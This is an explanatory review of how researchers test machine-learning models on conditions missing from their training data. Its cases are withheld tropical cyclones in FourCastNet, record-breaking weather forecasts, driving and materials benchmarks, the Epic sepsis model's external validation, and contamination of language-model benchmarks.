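A gray swan is a weather event that is physically possible but so rare that the training record doesn't contain it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They tested FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

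| Training set | What the team removed | Strong-cyclone samples left |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | All |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a Category 3–5 cyclone, 25% of the data | None |
| Random removal | The same amount of other data, with the same seasonal pattern | All |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | Samples with a Category 3–5 cyclone there | About half |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Samples with a Category 3–5 cyclone there | About nine tenths |

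They trained five networks on each training set, 25 in all, and each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 5,100 forecasts per training set.

The team measured a cyclone's intensity by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. They removed samples with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5, and counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. These categories are specific to ERA5. By measured wind speed, more than 20 storms in those years were Category 5.

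The versions differed in their forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h within a day. Almost all forecasts from the full and random-removal networks showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on those networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

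The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for about a day, but then the predicted storm nearly stopped intensifying. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, they predicted that the storm would weaken back towards pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. A tester who only counted forecasts below the threshold would have scored those as successes.

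Networks trained with random samples removed forecast intensity about as well as networks trained on all the data, so a smaller training set can't explain the failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones also predicted the storms' tracks about as well as those trained on all the data. Tracks depend largely on the winds around a storm, and those winds aren't rare.

The team also looked for a physical cause. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure force in a cyclone roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

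g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the wind around the storm, g gravitational acceleration and f the strength of the Coriolis effect. The full networks broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, about as badly, within the uncertainty, as the networks trained without strong cyclones. The imbalance therefore doesn't seem to explain the latter's errors, since the full networks predicted the storms' strength fairly well even though their wind and pressure fields were inconsistent with each other.

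### Why the global scores looked normal

All these networks had similar accuracy for the weather of the whole globe and of the tropics, and for Category 1 and 2 storms. An invented calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a model's typical pressure error (the root of the mean squared error) is 3 hPa, and it then makes an error of 20 hPa inside a storm that covers 0.1% of the Earth's surface. The global error becomes

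√(0.999 × 3² + 0.001 × 20²) ≈ 3.06 hPa.

If such a storm exists on one day in four, the error over the whole period is about 3.02 hPa. A model can therefore fail on every violent cyclone and worsen its global score by less than 1%. The storms are too rare and small to change the average much, and adding more years of ordinary weather wouldn't make the failure easier to see. To find it, a tester has to score the regime separately and use a quantity that matters there, since storm tracks alone would also have missed it.

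The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other current weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but they stress that other extremes need their own tests. The gap between training and test was also wide, since the networks were trained on nothing stronger than Category 2 in the tropics and had to forecast Category 5. A model trained on all past storms would more often have to forecast one slightly stronger than any on record, and these results don't show how quickly its forecasts would get worse as storms exceeded the record by more.

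### Stronger events and events from elsewhere

The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones still had many storms with pressures below 988 hPa in their training data, all outside the tropics, but these didn't help them predict the test storms. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water vapour, and the two have different wind patterns at the same pressure. If the team had defined "unseen" by the lowest pressure anywhere on Earth in the training data, the test storms would have counted as familiar.

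Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast intensification for every Category 5 storm there, and those trained without strong North Atlantic storms did the same in the Atlantic. Many of these forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from that ocean did about as well as the full networks. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between oceans surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal location and a network could have learned patterns specific to one ocean.

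Both sets of networks still did worse overall than those trained on the full dataset. Networks may learn less about local cyclones from those in another basin, or they may have had fewer strong cyclones to learn from. The existing control can't distinguish between these explanations because it keeps every strong cyclone. A second control could remove the same number of strong cyclones at random from all basins.

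Extrapolation differs from transfer. A model extrapolates if it handles an event stronger than any comparable event in its training data. It transfers if it handles an event that is new to one region but comparable to events elsewhere in its training data. Meteorologists often use local records to judge whether an event is unprecedented, but many AI weather models scale each variable by its global average and spread, so rain that breaks a local record can be well within the range such a model has learned.

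*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, summarises a follow-up study of Dubai's 2024 rainfall by Sun, Hassanzadeh and three co-authors. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead, even though it was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. The proposed explanation is "translocation", meaning that the models had learned from dynamically similar events in other regions. Retraining a model without those events would test this more directly, because the forecast should then fail if the explanation is right.

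The Dubai and withheld-cyclone results are compatible, although the first seems to show that AI models can predict unprecedented weather and the second that they can't. In both cases, a model did well if its training data contained similar events of similar strength somewhere in the world. A successful forecast of a local record therefore doesn't show that a model can predict events stronger than any in its training data, because it may have learned from similar events elsewhere.

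### Generating storms beyond a boundary

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a rainstorm and generates many possible continuations, which engineers could use to test flood defences where the rainfall record is short. The data cover southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024 and come from a weather model's hourly rainfall fields.

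The team set a boundary beyond which combinations of duration and peak intensity counted as extreme, and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. For a 40-hour storm peaking at 100 mm an hour, that means a duration of 32 to 50 hours and a peak of 80 to 125 mm an hour. The share didn't fall systematically for more severe storms. Tsao and colleagues cite the cyclone experiment and conclude that their own model supports some extrapolation.

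Generating storms is an easier task than forecasting them, however. A useful collection needs some members that resemble the real event, while a forecast has to say what will happen this time. Suppose only 10% of a generator's continuations resemble a given storm. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%.

The collection would almost always include the storm, although nine out of ten continuations were wrong. The team also set StormGen to generate an extreme storm, as defined from the training data, though they didn't give it the withheld storm's own duration or intensity. A forecaster doesn't know in advance that the storm will be extreme. FourCastNet had to predict that from the state of the atmosphere, and it couldn't do so without strong cyclones in its training data.

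StormGen matched Harvey only loosely. From one hour of rainfall, it produced 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median continuation brought 268 mm of rain in the first 24 hours, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The reference figure of 168 mm lies within the generated range, but the median is 60% too high. StormGen's storms tend to be longer and wetter than observed ones, and this bias may have helped it reach the withheld region.

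Tsao and colleagues don't report a control model trained with the extreme storms included, so it isn't clear how much withholding them reduced the match. A test closer to forecasting would also start from ordinary storms, leave out the request for an extreme one and count false alarms. The researchers say the generated storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain occurs. An excess of very wet storms may be acceptable for testing a drainage system against a range of bad storms.

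### Withheld driving scenes

The regime to withhold is fairly obvious for weather, but a driving scene can be unusual in many ways, so Navarro and colleagues built three benchmarks from the same recorded scenes.

| Benchmark | Withheld scenes |
|---|---|
| BackgroundAgents | The 15% with the most irrelevant road users, whom the researchers then delete from the scene |
| EgoSafeShift | The 15% with the highest safety-relevance score from the car's point of view |
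| Environments | Groups of road layouts that stand apart most clearly from the rest, mostly long straight roads with few crossings |

They compared four published prediction models with a naive one, a small network that knows only the car's own past movement and nothing about the map or other traffic. For each of five error measures, they computed

√[(reference error on seen scenes / model's error on seen scenes) × (reference error on withheld scenes / model's error on withheld scenes)],

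and averaged the results. A value above 1 means that the model's errors are smaller than the reference's. For the quality score, the reference is the naive model. For the stability score, it is the same kind of model trained and tested on a random split. The table averages the published scores over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
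| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate.

Averaging several measures into one score can also hide a poor result on one of them. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer has a quality score of 3.26, yet its rate of predicted collisions in the withheld scenes was 6.6%, against 5.3% for the naive model. Three of the five measures are distances between predicted and actual positions. Wayformer's distances were four to five times smaller than the naive model's, which outweighed its higher collision rate in the average.

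Wayformer's stability on the same benchmark is 1.03, which would suggest that the shift did no harm. But its final position error was 2.11 m on seen scenes and 2.36 m on withheld ones. With a random split, the two figures were 2.31 and 2.33 m. Taking the dangerous scenes out made the seen part easier, and that gain offset the loss on the withheld part:

√(2.31/2.11 × 2.33/2.36) ≈ 1.04.

Stability also mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with that of difficulty. The reference model's test scenes are chosen at random, whereas the other model's are the dangerous ones, which may be harder for any model. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a control model on data that includes some dangerous scenes, like the control for cyclones, and test it and the model trained without them on the same separate set of dangerous scenes. The difference between their errors would measure the effect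 of unfamiliarity.

Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark and attribute all differences to the shift, but their results give some reason to doubt this. The naive model's final position error was about 8 m on both parts of the Environments split and about 10.6 m on both parts of the random split. Both splits divide the same collection of scenes, so easier scenes in one part should leave harder ones in the other. The lower error on both parts of Environments therefore suggests that the training run for that split went better. Because the naive model is the reference for quality, this would also have lowered every other model's quality score on Environments. Several runs per split, as in the cyclone experiment, would show how large such differences normally are.

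### Checking that a withheld set is unseen

Removing a named category from the training data doesn't guarantee that the remaining data lack similar cases. In many of the materials tasks, Li and colleagues withheld every compound containing one chemical element and measured success by the R² of the predicted formation energies. The neural network ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements in one database, and a much simpler tree-based model did so for 68%, although neither had any data on how the missing element bonds.

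The way the models represent elements explains much of this. The models receive properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a withheld element still resembles elements in the training data. A language model that reads each element as a separate word performed worst on most of these tasks, although it did well on ordinary test data. Withholding the same element can therefore be a much harder test for one model than for another. Removing a crystal type may create an even smaller gap. For example, removing all cubic crystals leaves slightly distorted versions of them in the training data.

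Li and colleagues call a test set "statistically" OOD if the distribution of some attribute differs from training, and "representationally" OOD if its points fall outside the region that the training data cover in the model's features. A single withheld group can contain both covered and uncovered cases. When they withheld the magnesium compounds in one database from training, 76% of those compounds lay in covered regions, and R² was much lower on the remaining 24%. Reporting the two parts separately makes sense, because an average over them mainly reflects how many covered cases the group contains.

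This check can wrongly count a new case as covered, because a network that has never learned the feature that makes the case different may place it among familiar ones. Two other signs don't depend on a map of the features. The first is the error itself, which was lower on compounds of five or more elements than on ordinary test data, so that test can hardly have been demanding. The second is the effect of more training data, which steadily reduced the error on those compounds, as it does on ordinary test data. But when the researchers withheld hydrogen and increased the training set from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold, because the extra data made the network more biased towards chemistry without hydrogen.

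A model that clearly fails on a withheld regime can still be useful there. ALIGNN systematically overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds, but its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.9. It could therefore still rank those materials well, and a simple linear correction might remove much of the error.

*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) compares each robot test with the training examples closest to it. Its method, RADAR, uses the learned features of a robot-control model to find the nearest demonstrations. A vision-language model then compares each demonstration with the test's opening image and instruction. The test is in-distribution if at least one demonstration matches it in both appearance and required movement. It needs visual generalization if demonstrations match it only in movement, and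 behavioural generalization if none matches it in movement.

The researchers tested RADAR on more than 2,300 variations of three kinds of task, all with known correct labels. The table shows the best-performing vision-language model for each kind of task.

| Task | All tests labelled correctly | Tests needing new movements labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 92.5% | 100% |
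| Unzipping a lunch bag | 72.8% | 54.0% |
| Folding a dress | 64.3% | 57.5% |

Over 96% of the retrieved sets of demonstrations contained an example needed for the right answer. The vision-language models mostly failed at the comparison, where they missed subtle changes such as a rotated bag or a slightly different dress size. These mistakes matter when checking a withheld set, because a test that needs new movements belongs in the most demanding category, and any wrong label makes it look more familiar than it is. For the lunch bag and the dress, the models mislabeled over 40% of such tests.

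RADAR is still useful for finding tests worth rechecking. Gao and colleagues applied it to a collection of over a million demonstrations and to tests that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. Some tests labelled in-distribution had people in the background, and RADAR classified them as visual generalization. A reader can inspect the retrieved examples behind such a label. The method needs access to the training data, and it can't detect differences that appear only once the robot starts to move, such as how tightly a part fits.

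## Systems observed under conditions they had not met

In the cyclone and driving experiments, researchers chose which cases to withhold from training. They can also wait for conditions that a finished system's training data lacked, then compare the system's output with what happened. They do not control how hard such a shift is, and they test the system people actually use, with whatever gaps its training data have.

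Nobody controls the shift in these observations. When a hospital installs a model from elsewhere, the patients, laboratories and doctors' habits all differ at once, so a fall in accuracy has several possible causes. Extreme events are also rare, and people may record outcomes selectively, for example by holding an inquiry into a missed disaster but forgetting a false alarm.

### Weather records set after the training period

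Weather suits this kind of test because archives hold both the forecasts and the outcomes for the whole globe. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, divided the Earth's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather, from 1979 to 2017. AI weather models train on almost exactly those years. A later value counted as a heat record if

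x(s, t) > the highest x(s, t′) at any training time t′ in the same calendar month,

where x(s, t) is the temperature in cell s at time t. Wind records follow the same rule, and cold records use the lowest value.

The year 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up about 0.09% of the 179 million combinations of cell and time in that year's test. A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days, so the heat records aren't independent.

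The team compared three neural networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European weather centre ECMWF, which solves physical equations. Each network produces a single forecast. For all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three networks had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The team found the same pattern for 2018.

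The networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Most of this growth was bias. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant. The networks also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data.

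A cap would produce this pattern. If a model could never forecast more than an old record of 38 °C, it would be at least 1 degree too low on a day of 39 °C and at least 4 degrees too low on a day of 42 °C. But a straight line can also appear without a cap. Suppose the temperature, measured from the seasonal normal, is the forecast plus an unpredictable part. Both are normally distributed and independent, with variances S and N, and no forecast could do better. On days that turn out to be y degrees above normal, the average forecast is

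y × S / (S + N).

If the predictable part of the temperature has four times the variance of the unpredictable part, the average forecast is 2 degrees too low on days 10 degrees above normal and 3 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above normal. A tester who picks the hottest days tends to pick days when the unpredictable part was large. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how even the most skilful forecasts will look poor when much of the outcome is unpredictable and the evaluation covers only extreme outcomes.

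This effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the networks and HRES, because it applies to HRES too. The networks were also furthest behind in the first few days, when the weather is most predictable and the effect should be weakest.

### Why scoring only the records rewards exaggeration

Selecting test cases by their outcome can also reward false alarms. Suppose a town reaches 42 °C on one summer day in a hundred and 30 °C on the others. A program that always forecasts 42 °C has no error on the extreme days. A program that forecasts 40 °C on those days and 30 °C on the rest is off by 2 degrees on the extreme days and exact on the others. If the tester scores only the extreme days, the first program scores better, although it gives 99 false alarms for every correct warning. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), forecasters who know that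 only extreme events count have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of those events.

Zhang and colleagues also reported errors for all weather, which would expose a model that always forecasts extremes. They measured recall, the share of actual records that a model forecast, and precision, the share of its forecast records that occurred. To allow for cautious models, they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by the same number of standard deviations and recorded precision and recall after each shift. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for all three kinds of record. This is stronger evidence than the errors on records alone, because a model can't raise its precision at a given recall just by forecasting extremes more often.

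Another check compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases selected by the forecasts instead of the outcomes. In these cases both had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This selection avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but it leaves out every false alarm that only HRES gave.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same definition of a record to 2022. They used operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, and compared all the forecasts with the same reference data, ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at each moment.

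| Record type | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that didn't occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

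HRES missed the fewest records, but about two thirds of the heat records it forecast never happened. When the researchers scored only observed records, HRES generally came first, as it had in the earlier study. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three networks at longer lead times.

The second score is also asymmetric, penalizing a false alarm more than a missed record. If the old record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C for a day that reaches 41 °C receives a penalty of 1 unit, while a forecast of 41 °C for a day that reaches 39 °C receives a penalty of 3. Someone who fears an unannounced heatwave more than an unnecessary warning would want the opposite weighting.

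Biegert and colleagues also used the outcomes to correct each model's tendency to forecast too high or too low, then scored the corrected forecasts. HRES no longer had a consistent lead. They conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. This is hard to reconcile with the precision and recall results from 2020. The two studies used different years, model versions and corrections. Biegert and colleagues fitted their correction separately at each grid point, while the earlier study applied the same shift everywhere.

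### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Weather services usually issue an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because these ensembles learn from the same historical data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this for heat on land in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They compared two AI systems, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS, and with a version of IFS they had corrected statistically.

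The main measure of whether a forecast gave records the right probability was the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over IFS, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every ensemble member | Records observed per record forecast |
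|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | none | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The share of records above every member is calculated only from cases that turned out to be records, so exaggerated forecasts improve this measure too. The corrected IFS did as well on it as the AI ensembles, but forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The Brier score and the last column are stronger evidence for the AI systems, and tests against weather stations gave the same overall result. *Beyond the record* (2026) likewise reports that AI ensembles did better than leading physics-based systems beyond local records for most of the variables and lead times it examined.

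Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier comparison with HRES was unfair. A network trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES calculates a single possible outcome. This can explain why the networks missed more records, but it doesn't by itself explain their larger errors on those records. Suppose HRES were an independent random pick from the same range of possible outcomes. Its expected squared error for an actual outcome y would be

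(m − y)² + V,

where m is the average of the possible outcomes and V is their variance. A forecast of the average has an error of only (m − y)², so it would beat HRES even on record days.

HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. In 2022 it forecast too many heat records, which lowers the error on days when a record does occur. For wind it forecast about the right number of records, so it may have had better information there, or the networks' forecasts may have been even less extreme than the true average. The reference data may also have helped HRES that year, because they come from the same forecasting system.

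Record-breaking conditions may also resemble conditions in the training data. A temperature that breaks a grid cell's January record may be ordinary there in April, and the training data may contain similar events from elsewhere, as with the Dubai rainfall.

Some records may come from a change of data source. When Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's operational data for 2020 instead of ERA5 but kept the ERA5 limits, the number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235, which they suggest may be due to the operational data's finer resolution. Heat records rose only from 162,751 to 170,136, so the heat results are less of a concern. Biegert and colleagues combined the same two data sources, and their wind results could be affected much more.

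### Forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones

AI ensembles also did well in a study of cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3 with the IFS ensemble on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. They then compared FGN and an operational version of GenCast with the IFS ensemble on 53 storms from 2025.

The track score measures how well an ensemble predicted a storm's location. The storm's positions in the ensemble's members are turned into a smooth probability map, and the score is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the storm's actual position, so lower is better. It covers only the 106 earlier and 41 later storms that appeared in enough members of every ensemble.

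| Storms | Ensemble | Members containing the storm | Track score | Storms with a better track score than IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 74.9% | 13.31 | 68% |
| | FourCastNet 3 | 73.5% | 13.39 | 58% |
| | IFS | 72.4% | 13.49 | |
| 2025 | FGN | 78.9% | 12.13 | 90% |
| | GenCast, operational | 78.0% | 12.55 | 78% |
| | IFS | 66.2% | 13.06 | |

FGN led IFS by 0.93, meaning it typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times the probability density that IFS did. If the storms are independent, a 90% win rate over 41 storms has a 95% interval of roughly 77 to 96%. In the earlier period, GenCast led by only 0.18, or a factor of 1.2.

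In 2025, the AI systems FGN and GenCast placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately than IFS, but they underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS stayed closer to the reference. Their ensembles also had too little spread, so the actual winds fell outside the forecast range too often. Both systems were trained on ERA5, which underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and then on ECMWF's operational data. Their storms still had intensities close to ERA5's, so the weak winds may come partly from weak winds in the training data rather than from an inability to forecast stronger ones.

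Chalumeau and colleagues also selected storms by outcome. They included only storms that reached hurricane strength at some point, with winds of at least 64 knots, and no periods without a cyclone. A system that predicted cyclones in calm weather would therefore not have been penalized. This matters less for the track score, which evaluates the predicted path of a known storm, than for the share of members that contain a storm.

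The cyclone results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Both studies found that AI models make extreme winds too weak. The cyclone study's clearest success was in predicting location, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. Even the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones had predicted tracks about as well as those trained on the full data. GenCast and FGN had strong cyclones in their training data, and nobody checked whether the 178 test storms differed from those in any important way.

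The heat results conflict more directly, since Zhang and colleagues expected ensembles to struggle with records, and the ensembles did not struggle with record heat. To find out whether AI systems can forecast unprecedented weather, researchers would have to separate the records that have close counterparts in the training data from those that don't. They could then score the ensembles on each group and include false alarms in the scores.

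### The Epic sepsis model at another hospital

A model's forecast doesn't change the weather, and instruments record the weather whatever the forecast was. In a hospital, doctors decide which tests to order, and those decisions can affect both a model's inputs and the diagnosis that testers later treat as the correct answer. The model's alerts can then change what the doctors do.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns doctors about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

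The usual measure for such a model is the AUC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83% of the other stays. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those and gave about 159 false alarms.

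The difference in AUC is a poor measure of how moving to a new hospital affected the model, because the definition of sepsis changed too. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it begins. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who already suspected an infection.

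Michigan wasn't an isolated case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results for 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that sampling error explains almost none of the variation between the results. The average is therefore a poor predictor of performance at any particular hospital.

### The newer version at four health systems

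Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use at four US health systems, with 227,091 patient visits and 7,401 cases of sepsis. At each site they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases in the analysis.

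| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
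| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version's AUC matched or exceeded Epic's range at three sites and fell just below it at Michigan. At every site it was higher than the AUC of the old version, which ran silently on the same visits and scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

The Michigan and Oregon data came from specialist university hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission. Emory's data included community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whatever their ability to pay. The researchers think the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins outside the hospital, which would favour Emory and MetroHealth.

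The mix of patients without sepsis can also change the AUC. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 for distinguishing sepsis patients from other seriously ill people, and 0.95 for distinguishing them from people with minor complaints. The overall AUC is 0.85 if half the patients without sepsis have minor complaints and 0.93 if 90% do, although the model is no better at picking out sepsis on a ward. The median visit without sepsis lasted 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 0.7 at Michigan and 1.0 in Oregon, so patient mix probably explains part of the difference in AUC between hospitals.

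The study also can't show how a single fixed model transfers from one hospital to another. Every site had adjusted the new version to its own past patients before using it, so the researchers tested four related models. These results are useful to a hospital that plans to adjust the model the same way, but they don't measure how the unadjusted model would perform.

Excluding some cases makes the results look better than they were for patients overall. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. If the model gave none of those patients a usable warning, it caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients may have arrived too ill for any model to have warned anyone in time.

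The way the researchers identified sepsis could also have raised the scores. They counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so if the model missed a case that nobody treated, it didn't count as a miss. An alert might also have prompted those orders and then been counted as correct because of them. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change when the new version was introduced, which suggests this effect was small. But the old version had already been sending alerts, which may have affected the earlier rate too. A silent trial would have kept the new alerts hidden from doctors, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Even then, someone would have had to review the records of untreated patients to find cases that both the doctors and the model had missed.

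## Language models whose training data are undisclosed

The companies behind the leading language models don't disclose their training texts, so outsiders can't be certain that a test question is unseen. Much of the training text comes from the web, where test questions and their answers also circulate. A good score may therefore reflect both recall of old answers and the ability to solve new questions. The training periods of weather models, by contrast, are public, so a tester can be sure that a model never learned from a heatwave in 2020.

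### What contamination does to a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share c of the test and solves a share g of the rest. Its score is

c + (1 − c)g.

A score of 85% alone doesn't show how many answers the model recalled from its training data. The model could have recalled none and solved 85% of the questions, or recalled half and solved 70% of the rest.

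Outsiders can't search undisclosed training data for the test questions. The developer can, but a search for exact matches would miss questions that had been translated or reworded.

Outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's own series of puzzle tests. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use grids of coloured squares, which language models receive as grids of digits. In its written reasoning on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This matches the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The match is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private ones used for scoring. A model could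 also memorise a test without its output showing this.

Training can weaken a test even if the training data include none of its questions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the test's style, check the solutions with a program, train on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times. If the private puzzles come from the same narrow family, nearly all of them will resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of its test, whether or not developers intended it.

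Testers have four main ways around the problem, and each leaves something uncertain.

| Approach | What the tester knows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the training data end | These exact questions are new | Whether the model learned from similar ones |
| Variants of known problems | The method of solution is unchanged | Whether the variants are harder for other reasons |
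| Small models trained on known data | What the training data lacked | Whether large models behave the same way |
| Newly built environments | These environments didn't exist before | Whether developers trained on imitations |

### Questions newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised a question first written after its cutoff, the date when its training data ends. But testers have to rely on the developer for that date, and a model may receive further training later or search the web during the test.

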